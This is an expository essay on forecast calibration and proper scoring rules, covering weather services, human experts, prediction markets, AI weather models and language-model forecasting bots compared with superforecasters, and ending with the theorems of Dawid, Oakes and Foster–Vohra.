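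Some calibrated forecasters cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose forecaster D, who is also calibrated, says 0% on 25 days, all of them dry, and 58.7% on the other 75, of which 44 are wet. Neither A nor D can imitate the other, because A has no group of days that are certain to be dry and D has no group that is wet 80% of the time. Someone who needs a guaranteed dry day would prefer D, and someone looking for a day that will very probably be wet would prefer A.

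### How calibrated forecasters can always disagree

Forecaster A and the forecaster who always says 44% are both calibrated, but they disagree on all 100 days. Two calibrated forecasters can also disagree when each knows something the other does not. Suppose that over another 100 days one forecaster looks only at the air pressure and another only at the wind.

| | West wind | East wind |
|---|---|---|
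| Pressure falling | 20 of 25 days wet | 15 of 25 days wet |
| Pressure rising | 10 of 25 days wet | 5 of 25 days wet |

The first forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain when the pressure is falling and 30% when it is rising. The second gives 60% in a west wind and 40% in an east wind. Each forecast matches the frequency of rain in its row or column, so both forecasters are calibrated, but they never give the same number. Calibration compares each forecast with an average over a group of days, and the two forecasters group the days differently.

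On days when the pressure was falling and the wind was from the east, one forecaster said 70%, the other said 40%, and it rained 60% of the time. Both were wrong about those days as a group, although each passed her own calibration check. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves more generally that when any two models disagree substantially, we can use their disagreement to show from data that at least one is wrong and to improve it.

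DeGroot and Fienberg point out that the average of two calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated. In this example the averages are 65%, 55%, 45% and 35%, but the observed frequencies are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The average separates the days better than the pressure forecaster alone, but its score is slightly worse, at 0.2125 compared with 0.2100. Replacing the four averages with the observed frequencies would lower the score to 0.2000.

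### Recalibration

This correction is called recalibration. If we replace B's 30% with 20%, her Brier score falls from 0.1830 to 0.1780. The improvement is exactly her calibration error of 0.005, because the groups of days, the resolution and the uncertainty have not changed. Siegert uses this to derive Murphy's formula more simply. The calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated score, and the resolution is the base-rate forecaster's score minus the recalibrated score.

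B knows no more about the weather after the correction. Her 20% forecasts cover the same 50 days as her 30% forecasts did, and she still can't tell which 10 of them will be wet. Zhu and Ebert say that a statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution. In the study of scientific hypotheses, Platt scaling, a common method that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one smooth curve, improved calibration but left the models' ability to rank hypotheses unchanged.

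To improve her resolution, B would have to divide the 50 days into wetter and drier groups, which takes new information or better use of what she has. The available evidence can make a large difference. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave language models stored search results about questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Changing the search provider moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models.

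### Calibeating

We corrected B's forecasts after seeing the weather on all 100 days. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to make the correction while forecasts are still arriving. Each time a forecaster announces a value, the method replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she announced that value. If she says 70%, and it has rained on 40% of her previous 70% days, the new forecast is 40%. In the long run, the new forecasts beat her Brier score by at least her calibration error, however the weather behaves. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

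Hart's (2024) lecture slides, *Calibeating*, give a small example. Wet and dry days alternate, and a forecaster says 80% before each wet day and 40% before each dry one, for a Brier score of 0.1. Once each forecast has appeared, the rule replaces 80% with 100% and 40% with 0%, and makes no further errors.

The proof relies on an identity for the variance. Let *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ be the outcomes on the days with one forecast value, and let *m*ᵢ be the average of the first *i* outcomes. Then

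Σ (*y*ᵢ − *m*ₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/*i*)(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ₋₁)².

The left side is the total penalty when we correct the forecasts in hindsight, using the final average. Without the factor 1 − 1/*i*, the right side would be the total penalty when we use only the average so far. Since that factor quickly approaches 1, the two penalties differ by at most ln *n* + 1. A forecaster without hindsight who uses *k* different values over *t* days therefore loses at most *k*(ln *t* + 1)/*t* per day. For three values and 10,000 days, the loss is at most about 0.003 per day.

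The rule can make forecasts worse on a short record, because the first few averages are unreliable. If rain is independent from day to day and B's three groups keep their frequencies, applying the rule for 100 days would on average worsen her score from 0.183 to about 0.20. The corrected forecasts would have the better average score only after about 670 days.

The corrected forecasts are not necessarily calibrated, but Foster and Hart also give a more complicated procedure, which uses some randomness, whose corrected forecasts are. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

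### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by announcing the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not even proper. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Under this rule, the penalty for a 70% forecast of rain is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not.

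Strictly proper rules reward calibration because, for any group of days, the forecast with the lowest average penalty is the observed frequency. They also reward resolution. If a forecaster learns to divide a group into two parts with different frequencies of rain, she gets a lower average penalty by forecasting each part's own frequency than by keeping the old forecast for both. Always saying 44% gives an average penalty of 0.2464 per day. The average penalties for A's three groups are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, which give 0.1780 overall when weighted by the number of days in each group.

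*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits into parts for calibration and resolution. A more refined forecaster therefore does better under every strictly proper rule. When neither forecaster is more refined, which one scores better can depend on the rule. A has a better Brier score than D, 0.178 to 0.182, but D has a better logarithmic score, 0.509 to 0.539, because that rule gives more credit for her 25 certain dry days. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, find that forecasts that are calibrated in the usual sense are also calibrated under every bounded proper rule, but forecasts that calibeat a rival under the Brier score may fail to do so under another rule.

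Researchers also use proper scores as rewards when training language models. In the study of scientific hypotheses, doing so substantially improved both calibration and the ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. But you can't tell from a better total score which quality improved. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper rules as training rewards and found that similar gains in the Brier score could come from different combinations of less bias, more information and less random noise.

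A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. Someone who wants to finish first in a contest may do better by gambling. Paleka et al. give the example of forecasting US politics before a presidential election with two equally likely winners. A forecaster could pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. She would have a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a much better chance of finishing first than a calibrated forecaster.

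## How well calibrated weather forecasters, other experts and language models are

US weather forecasters have one of the longest records of probability forecasts made by people. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) described results from routine rain forecasts and from experiments with maximum and minimum temperatures. They concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both. Meteorologists use "reliable" to mean calibrated. The probabilities were subjective, meaning that forecasters chose the numbers themselves after looking at the evidence.

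*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) describes three experiments that tested forecasters at four National Weather Service offices on less familiar tasks. In one, forecasters gave temperature ranges with a stated chance of containing the outcome. Another compared the chance of rain at a single point with the chance of rain somewhere in an area, and the third examined how "guidance" forecasts affected the forecasters' own rain probabilities. By 1984, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the service was also using statistical procedures to calculate probabilities for many kinds of weather. Records of its later forecasts therefore reflect the work of both people and computers.

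### Later checks of the Weather Service

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 US stations between November 2008 and October 2010. They compared the National Weather Service with two commercial providers, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. These are the average forecasts for the first two, which both forecast rain during a 12-hour period:

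| Provider and season | Days ahead | Average forecast | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Service, October–March | 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| Weather Service, October–March | 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| Weather Service, April–September | 1 | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| Weather Service, April–September | 3 | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Weather Channel, October–March | 1 | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Weather Channel, October–March | 3 | 19.6% | 21.6% |
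| Weather Channel, April–September | 1 | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Weather Channel, April–September | 3 | 19.2% | 21.8% |

The Weather Service's average forecasts are too low, and more so three days ahead than one. But its website did not display forecasts of 0% and usually left out forecasts of 10%. Bickel and his co-authors counted every missing forecast as 0%, which is how they thought most readers would interpret it. If a quarter of all forecasts had been 10% forecasts that the site left blank, counting them as 10% would raise the average by 2.5 percentage points, more than the winter gap for next-day forecasts. The table may therefore reflect what the website displayed more than what the forecasters believed.

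These averages also test only overall calibration, so they can hide errors at individual forecast values. A smaller comparison, *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* (2014), describes the Weather Service as proud that when its site gives a 60% chance of rain, the chance is 60%. The comparison rates The Weather Channel, which starts from the Weather Service's forecasts and data, as slightly more accurate overall. But Bickel and his co-authors found that in most cases The Weather Channel added no skill to the Weather Service's forecasts.

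### The wet bias

The Weather Channel's forecasts had what meteorologists call a wet bias, a tendency to forecast more rain than falls. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, measured it in 169,163 forecasts for 42 US locations, made between November 2004 and January 2006. The company did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim recorded them from its website every day.

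The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, and it rained 18.0% of the time. Most of the error was in the low forecasts. The channel forecast a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of the time. If those forecasts had been calibrated and the days independent, the frequency would have had a 99% chance of being between about 18.5% and 21.5%. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were close to the observed frequencies.

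A listener who knew this could have corrected the 20% forecasts to about 5%. Those forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.073, and calibration error accounted for 0.021 of it, or more than a quarter.

The usual explanation is that people notice when a forecaster rules out rain and it rains anyway, according to the 2014 comparison, but few complain about an unexpectedly dry afternoon. A forecaster who wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to say 20% when she believes 5%, even though a proper scoring rule would penalise her for it.

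Bickel and Kim offer a more mechanical explanation, based on conversations with a meteorologist at the company. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. An algorithm then made the smallest change to the probabilities that fitted the new description. This could raise many low probabilities without anyone intending to exaggerate. Both explanations could be true, since worry about complaints could influence which description a forecaster chose.

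Neither accounts for the forecasts more than a week ahead, which people rarely changed by hand. For the eighth day ahead, the Weather Channel gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. The average forecast rose from 19.8% for the seventh day to 26.5% for the eighth, although it rained about 21% of the time in both cases. Nothing in the atmosphere makes a 50% chance so rare, and Bickel and Kim attribute such patterns to the company's forecasting procedure, which included rules connecting probabilities to descriptions of the weather.

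By 2008–2010, the bias in next-day forecasts had nearly disappeared in the warm months, when it had earlier been largest, but it was still about 3 percentage points in the cool months.

### People outside meteorology

Most people are overconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the psychological research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, found that weather forecasters were an exception. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. They are usually right less often than they say, and the gap grows as the questions get harder. On very easy questions, they can be right as often as they say, or more often. People also give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate quantities. In many experiments, ranges that should have missed the correct value 2% of the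 time missed it at least 20% of the time.

Some of the effect of difficulty comes from how researchers select questions. If "hard" means that most people answered incorrectly, choosing hard questions also selects the cases in which confidence was misplaced. But people are also overconfident on sets of questions chosen without regard to how people answered them, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

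Professional experience does not guarantee better calibration. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) compared doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia with chest X-rays for more than 1,500 patients with a cough. When the doctors put the probability near 90%, fewer than a quarter of the patients had pneumonia. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so the doctors may have raised some estimates out of caution, much like the wet bias, but a hospital that needs probabilities would still have to correct them.

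Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked about 1,500 forecasts of political events by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated but somewhat underconfident. Events the analysts called likely happened even more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened even less often. Their organisation required numerical probabilities and kept a record of them, which few others do.

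Combining many people's forecasts also helps. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports the calibration of a crowd that forecast outbreaks and other health events. The calibration term of the Brier score was 0.0043 when the researchers grouped the forecasts by single percentage points and 0.0015 when they used groups 5 points wide. The square roots give typical gaps of 6.6 and 3.9 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from chance, because the narrower groups contain fewer forecasts. The researchers had to reweight the data because some questions stayed open up to 40 times as long as others and attracted up to 20 times as many forecasts.

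Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading. A typical contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents can be read as a 70% chance. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes a study of about a million resolved contracts and questions from three markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading. Overall, events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, across questions that ranged from hours to years ahead.

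The average conceals errors in particular subjects. *Tel Aviv University Study* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew article about the same research, reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and also found that calibration depended on the subject, as well as on how far away the event was. A market's record on similar questions is therefore a better guide to interpreting a price of 70 cents than its overall record.

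### Why weather forecasters do well

The most common explanation for weather forecasters' good calibration is that they get quick feedback. A rain forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while a political forecaster may wait years. Experiments support the idea that feedback improves calibration. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback on their calibration. The participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. About a third of the participants were already quite well calibrated on some tasks before training.

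The same experiments show why it helps to have many similar cases. What people had learned carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A weather forecaster doesn't need to transfer what she has learned, because she forecasts the same event at the same place every day. But a doctor sees patients with many different complaints, and a political forecaster may give a probability for a particular kind of treaty only once.

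But quick feedback and many similar cases are not enough for good calibration, since the Weather Channel's forecasters had both. They could see each evening whether it had rained, but to discover that their 20% forecasts were wrong, they needed a count of all the days on which they had said 20%, and the company was not archiving its forecasts. Somebody also had to care about the number. A forecaster who hears about every unexpected shower but never sees a reliability diagram learns to raise her low forecasts.

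Computer guidance is harder to assess because forecasters usually see the computer's output before choosing a number. The Weather Channel's longer forecasts give some evidence of how computers perform alone. People rarely edited the forecasts for days seven to nine, and most of those had almost no skill. Forecasts up to six days ahead were much better calibrated, and Bickel and Kim attribute much of the difference to the human forecasters. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the forecasts people edited were also for nearer days. Distant days are harder to forecast, but this need not harm calibration, since a forecaster who knows little can stay calibrated by giving the base rate.

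People seem to have improved the forecasts for the first six days, but they also introduced the bias in the low-probability forecasts. Unlike some recent AI models, the computers of 2005 were not trained to give calibrated probabilities.

### AI weather models

AI models can now forecast the weather with far less computing than traditional simulations. Several generate a set of possible outcomes, which can be used to calculate a range that should contain the actual temperature 90% of the time. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these ranges were that reliable in global forecasts for 2022–2024 from three leading models: Google DeepMind's GenCast, the European weather centre's AIFS-ENS, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physical simulation with learned components.

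In most cases the ranges were too narrow, so they contained the outcome less often than stated, but some of NeuralGCM's rainfall ranges were too wide. Correcting the ranges helped most for GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India, AIFS-ENS's temperatures over central Africa, and NeuralGCM's rainfall over the Sahara.

AIFS-ENS can be miscalibrated even though its developers trained it with a score based on the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as the chance that the temperature stays below 10 °C, below 11 °C and so on. The continuous ranked probability score is strictly proper, so a model that can represent the correct probabilities gets its best expected score by giving them. Wessel and colleagues explain that this guarantee fails when no setting of the model's parameters produces the correct probabilities. Training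 then finds the best compromise, which need not be calibrated.

For example, suppose a model forecasts temperature with a bell curve that is centred in the right place but must have the same width every day. Half the days are calm, and the temperature varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The other half are unsettled, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The expected continuous ranked probability score is lowest when the model's curve has a standard deviation of about 1.88 °C. The model's 90% range then extends 3.1 °C either side of the centre. It contains the temperature on almost all the calm days but only 70% of the unsettled ones, or 85% of days overall.

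With the logarithmic score, the best width would be 2.24 °C, and the range would cover 89% of days. Both scores are strictly proper, but they give different best widths because the model cannot represent both kinds of weather. Wessel and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which training on the continuous ranked probability score tends to give narrower forecasts than training on the logarithmic score. Real models can vary their widths, but their forecasts still involve subtler compromises of the same type.

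Asch and colleagues also found lower coverage on days when the temperature or rainfall was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. This result is less informative than it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can do badly on days selected by their outcomes. For example, someone who gives the long-term 5th to 95th percentiles as her 90% range every day will be right on 90% of all days, but never on a day above the 95th percentile. The two-part check that Wessel and colleagues used for strong winds avoids this problem.

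To correct the ranges, Asch and colleagues used a method called online conformal prediction, which adjusts each range according to the recent record. In its simplest form, it adds the same padding to both ends. After the outcome is known, the padding changes according to

new padding = old padding + *η* × (miss − 0.1),

where "miss" is 1 if the temperature fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and *η* controls the size of the change. If *η* is 0.5 °C, a miss adds 0.45 °C to each end and a hit removes 0.05 °C. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the padding stays level only when the range misses a tenth of the time.

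The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Over *T* forecasts, the share of misses equals 0.1 plus the total change in the padding divided by *ηT*. If the padding stays within limits, the second term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, whatever the weather. In practice, the corrected forecasts took days to come within 1 percentage point of the target and about a month to come within 0.1 points. The continuous ranked probability score hardly changed, so the improvement in coverage did not come from needlessly wide ranges.

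So training on a proper score did not produce the stated coverage, but a simple correction afterwards did. The correction guarantees coverage only on average over all days at a location. In the example with calm and unsettled weather, it would raise overall coverage from 85% to 90%, but the ranges would still be too wide in calm weather and too narrow in unsettled weather.

### Language models against human forecasters

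Language models forecast events such as elections, court rulings and company results, usually after searching the news. Researchers compare the models with superforecasters, who earned that name by their results in earlier forecasting tournaments, and with "Pro" forecasters, whom Metaculus hires for their records on its platform.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. Comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear difference.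 For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

The superforecasters had last given forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. This adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions. Its FutureEval tournament compares the combined forecast of ten Pros with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. The score for each question is

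100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

using the probabilities given to what actually happened. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 70%, and the event happens, the bots score −15.4. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores for six tournaments. The last column converts each score into a percentage.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the outcome, compared with the Pros' |
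|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In the results published on 1 December 2026, the Pros were ahead by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that a difference at least that large would be very common if the two teams were equally good. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the best bots were far ahead of the average one.

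A few questions can decide such a contest. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions in the spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the result was nearly level. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the bots give 1% to something that happens and the Pros give it 10%, the bots lose 230 points on that question. Averaged over the 99 questions, that is 2.3 points per question, more than the gap in the spring.

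Results in other contests are similar. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the bots, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. General-purpose models with a simple prompt do less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd in the spring cup, ahead of nearly all of the 1,130 people who entered, but in the lower half of the 54 who answered most of the questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

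Some critics doubt that ForecastBench measures independent forecasting, because many of its questions come from prediction markets and the systems can see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points to the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. But *The copier line* makes a similar objection, finding that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the market price, and none demonstrably beat it.

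The objection does not apply to FutureEval in the same form, because the Pros' forecasts were hidden from the bots. The objection matters for calibration because a system that repeats market prices will be about as well calibrated as the market. Its reliability diagram would reflect the traders' judgment, including their errors about wars and elections.

### How calibrated the models' stated probabilities are

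These results measure accuracy, which combines calibration and resolution. A bot could be as accurate as the Pros but better or worse calibrated, if a difference in resolution offset the difference in calibration. Its calibration therefore needs a separate check.

A language model can express confidence through the probability it calculates for each possible next word, or by writing a statement such as "Probability: 70%". The two can differ, and most people who use a model see only the written statement.

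Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, checked the written probabilities of five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Every model was overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest expected calibration error, at 0.12, and GPT-5.2 with the most reasoning had the largest, at 0.395. Only one model had a better Brier score than someone who always gave the base rate.

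Chance explains only part of these errors. A calibrated forecaster who spread 300 forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an average error of about 0.06. The best model's error was twice that, and the worst model's was more than six times 0.06.

The model that reasoned most was the worst calibrated, which is surprising because more reasoning helped in FutureEval. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The results may differ because the Metaculus bots searched the news and combined five forecasts for each question. Combining forecasts tends to moderate extreme ones. A model that works through a question only once may collect arguments for its first answer and become more confident in it.

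Newer models still have the problem. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% when judging scientific hypotheses, although Platt scaling corrected some of the error.

Prompts can correct some of it too. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots instructs the model to describe how each outcome could happen, and says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The advice about the status quo suits the tournament, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved as "no". On questions where change was more common, the same advice could make the forecasts too low.

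### Correcting the forecasts of the AIA Forecaster

Some systems that combine many forecasts make the opposite error. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast the same event separately. A supervisor model then examines where they disagree and produces a single forecast. These combined forecasts tended to stay too close to 50%, so the last step is a statistical correction that moves them towards 0% or 100%.

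The correction uses Platt scaling on the odds. If the forecast is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the simplest version raises them to a power *a*:

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ.

When *a* is greater than 1, every forecast other than 50% moves further from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. With *a* = √3, for example, 70% becomes 81%, 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same. The forecasts stay in the same order.

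The two forecasters who watched the pressure and the wind show why a combined forecast may need this adjustment. Each was calibrated, but when both signs pointed to rain, their average forecast was 65% and it rained 80% of the time. On those days, each forecaster had given a lower probability because they didn't know what the other knew, and averaging did not correct for this. Raising the odds to the power √3 changes the 65% forecast to about 75%. It also changes the 55% forecast to 59%, on days when it rained 60% of the time. The Brier score falls from 0.2125 to about 0.2016, close to the best possible score of 0.2000 for those four groups of days.

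The same correction would make an already calibrated forecaster's predictions worse. It would change forecaster A's 80% to 92% and her 20% to 8%, raising her Brier score from 0.178 to 0.189. It would worsen the predictions of an overconfident model, such as those in Nel's study, even more. Developers therefore have to use past forecasts and outcomes to choose the power, and check it again whenever they change the model, because a new model may err in the other direction.

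Alur, Stadie and colleagues found that their system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets, its forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave better results than the price alone. The forecasts must therefore have contained some information that the traders had not fully used.

Bot makers disagree about whether such corrections help. When Metaculus surveyed them after the spring tournament, some recommended measures against overconfidence, but respondents were divided on extremizing and other adjustments to the final forecast. Few of them could test their advice properly. Both groups could be right about their own bots, since a bot that relies on a single forecast may be overconfident, while one that averages many may be too cautious.

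## Whether passing the test shows that a forecaster knows anything

Good calibration does not by itself show that a forecaster knows anything about the world. Weather forecasters and forecasting bots study evidence before they give a probability. But a forecaster who has never looked at the sky can also be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by following a procedure that uses only her past forecasts and their outcomes. The procedure grew out of a debate about a theorem on what a forecaster must believe about her own record.

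### A Bayesian is certain that she will be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and updates them each day after seeing the weather. Dawid proved in 1982 that she must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

The theorem applies to any endless series of days a critic picks, not just to days grouped by the forecaster's own predictions, as long as he decides whether to include each day before its weather is known. He might pick Mondays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 70%. The forecaster is certain that her average forecast on those days will approach the share of them that are wet.

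The proof uses her error on each chosen day, which is the outcome minus the forecast. Her forecast is the average outcome she expects given everything she knows, so by her own probabilities the next error averages zero, whatever has happened so far. The running total of her errors is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and errors on different days are uncorrelated, so the total over *n* days has a standard deviation of at most √*n*/2. The average error then has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*n*), which is 5 percentage points for 100 days and half a point for 10,000.

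This makes a large gap improbable. To show that the gap disappears with probability 1, Dawid divides the error on the *n*th chosen day by *n* and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41.

A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability 1, and a standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

The theorem needs daily feedback. Suppose a forecaster announces her forecasts for the whole year on 1 January. She thinks it equally likely that rain will fall on 90% of days or on 50%. She has to say 70% for every day, even though she is certain that the frequency of rain will not be 70%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the conditions under which a Bayesian expects to be calibrated, and found that a Bayesian always expects to be if she knows the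 outcomes of all earlier events.

### Why Dawid found the theorem troubling

Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded the temperature she named 80 times. If her probabilities were right, the chance of this happening 80 or more times would be less than one in a billion. An onlooker would conclude that her model is wrong and add a few degrees to her next forecast.

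A Bayesian forecaster cannot conclude by updating that she is miscalibrated, because each forecast already took her whole record into account. If she wants to change a 70% forecast to 60% because events she gave 70% have happened less often than that, then 70% was not her probability given what she knew. Dawid concluded that a Bayesian who recalibrates her daily forecasts is incoherent, meaning that her probabilities contradict one another. To stay coherent, she must treat her own miscalibration as impossible, however strong the evidence for it.

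He thought no sensible forecaster could be so sure of herself. He advised treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a medical diagnosis program, which its users would modify or discard once its predictions clearly failed. But he admitted that this was incoherent and was not guaranteed to give better forecasts.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, thought the theorem less damaging. Coherence is a weak requirement, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. And a forecaster could have all the probabilities that the theorem assumes only if she foresaw every future discovery in meteorology and decided in advance how it would change her forecasts. Kadane seems right that no person can do this. A real forecaster never had a complete set of earlier beliefs, so she need not be contradicting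 one when she revises her model. But his reply also means that a listener can learn nothing from her confidence in her future calibration, since the forecaster who is sure of rain on odd-numbered days only is just as confident.

### A rainmaker who defeats every fixed rule

Dawid thought the conflict would disappear if some coherent set of starting probabilities produced calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of weather. He doubted that one existed, and Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none does. Oakes imagined weather that depends on the forecast in such a way that the frequency of rain never matches it. If the forecast *x* is at most 50%, it rains with probability *x* + ½, and if *x* is higher, it rains with probability 1 − *x*. For example, it rains 80% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%.

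Dawid, in his discussion of Oakes's note, gave a simpler example, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose a forecaster initially considers every long-run frequency of rain equally likely. By the laws of probability, her forecast after *r* wet days out of *n* is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 50% | dry |
| 2 | 1/3 = 33% | wet |
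| 3 | 2/4 = 50% | dry |
| 4 | 2/5 = 40% | wet |
| 5 | 3/6 = 50% | dry |
| 6 | 3/7 = 43% | wet |

The pattern continues for ever. It never rains when she says 50%, and it always rains when she says less.

No other fixed rule does better, because it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. The expected calibration error is therefore at least 0.5 for any method that turns the past into one definite forecast. Knowing how the weather works does not help the forecaster, because changing her forecast can change the weather. Yet the weather in the table alternates, so an outsider whose forecasts did not affect it could predict it perfectly.

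She fails only because the test treats almost identical forecasts separately. After 100 days, her expected calibration error is about 0.51. Half the days were wet, so changing all her forecasts to 50% would make her perfectly calibrated. Most of them were already close to 50%, so the average change would be only about 1 percentage point, and her distance to calibration is at most about 0.01.

### Forecasts chosen at random

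The rainmaker in Dawid's example needs to know the day's forecast before he chooses the weather. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) removes this advantage by letting the forecaster choose her forecast at random. She might toss a coin and forecast a 49% chance of rain if it lands heads and 51% if it lands tails. The rainmaker may know her method and everything that has happened so far, but he has to choose the weather before he sees the coin, so he can no longer make it rain exactly when she says less than 50%.

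Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes in a suitable way will be calibrated in the long run against every possible rainmaker. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true". It was published seven years after the technical report.

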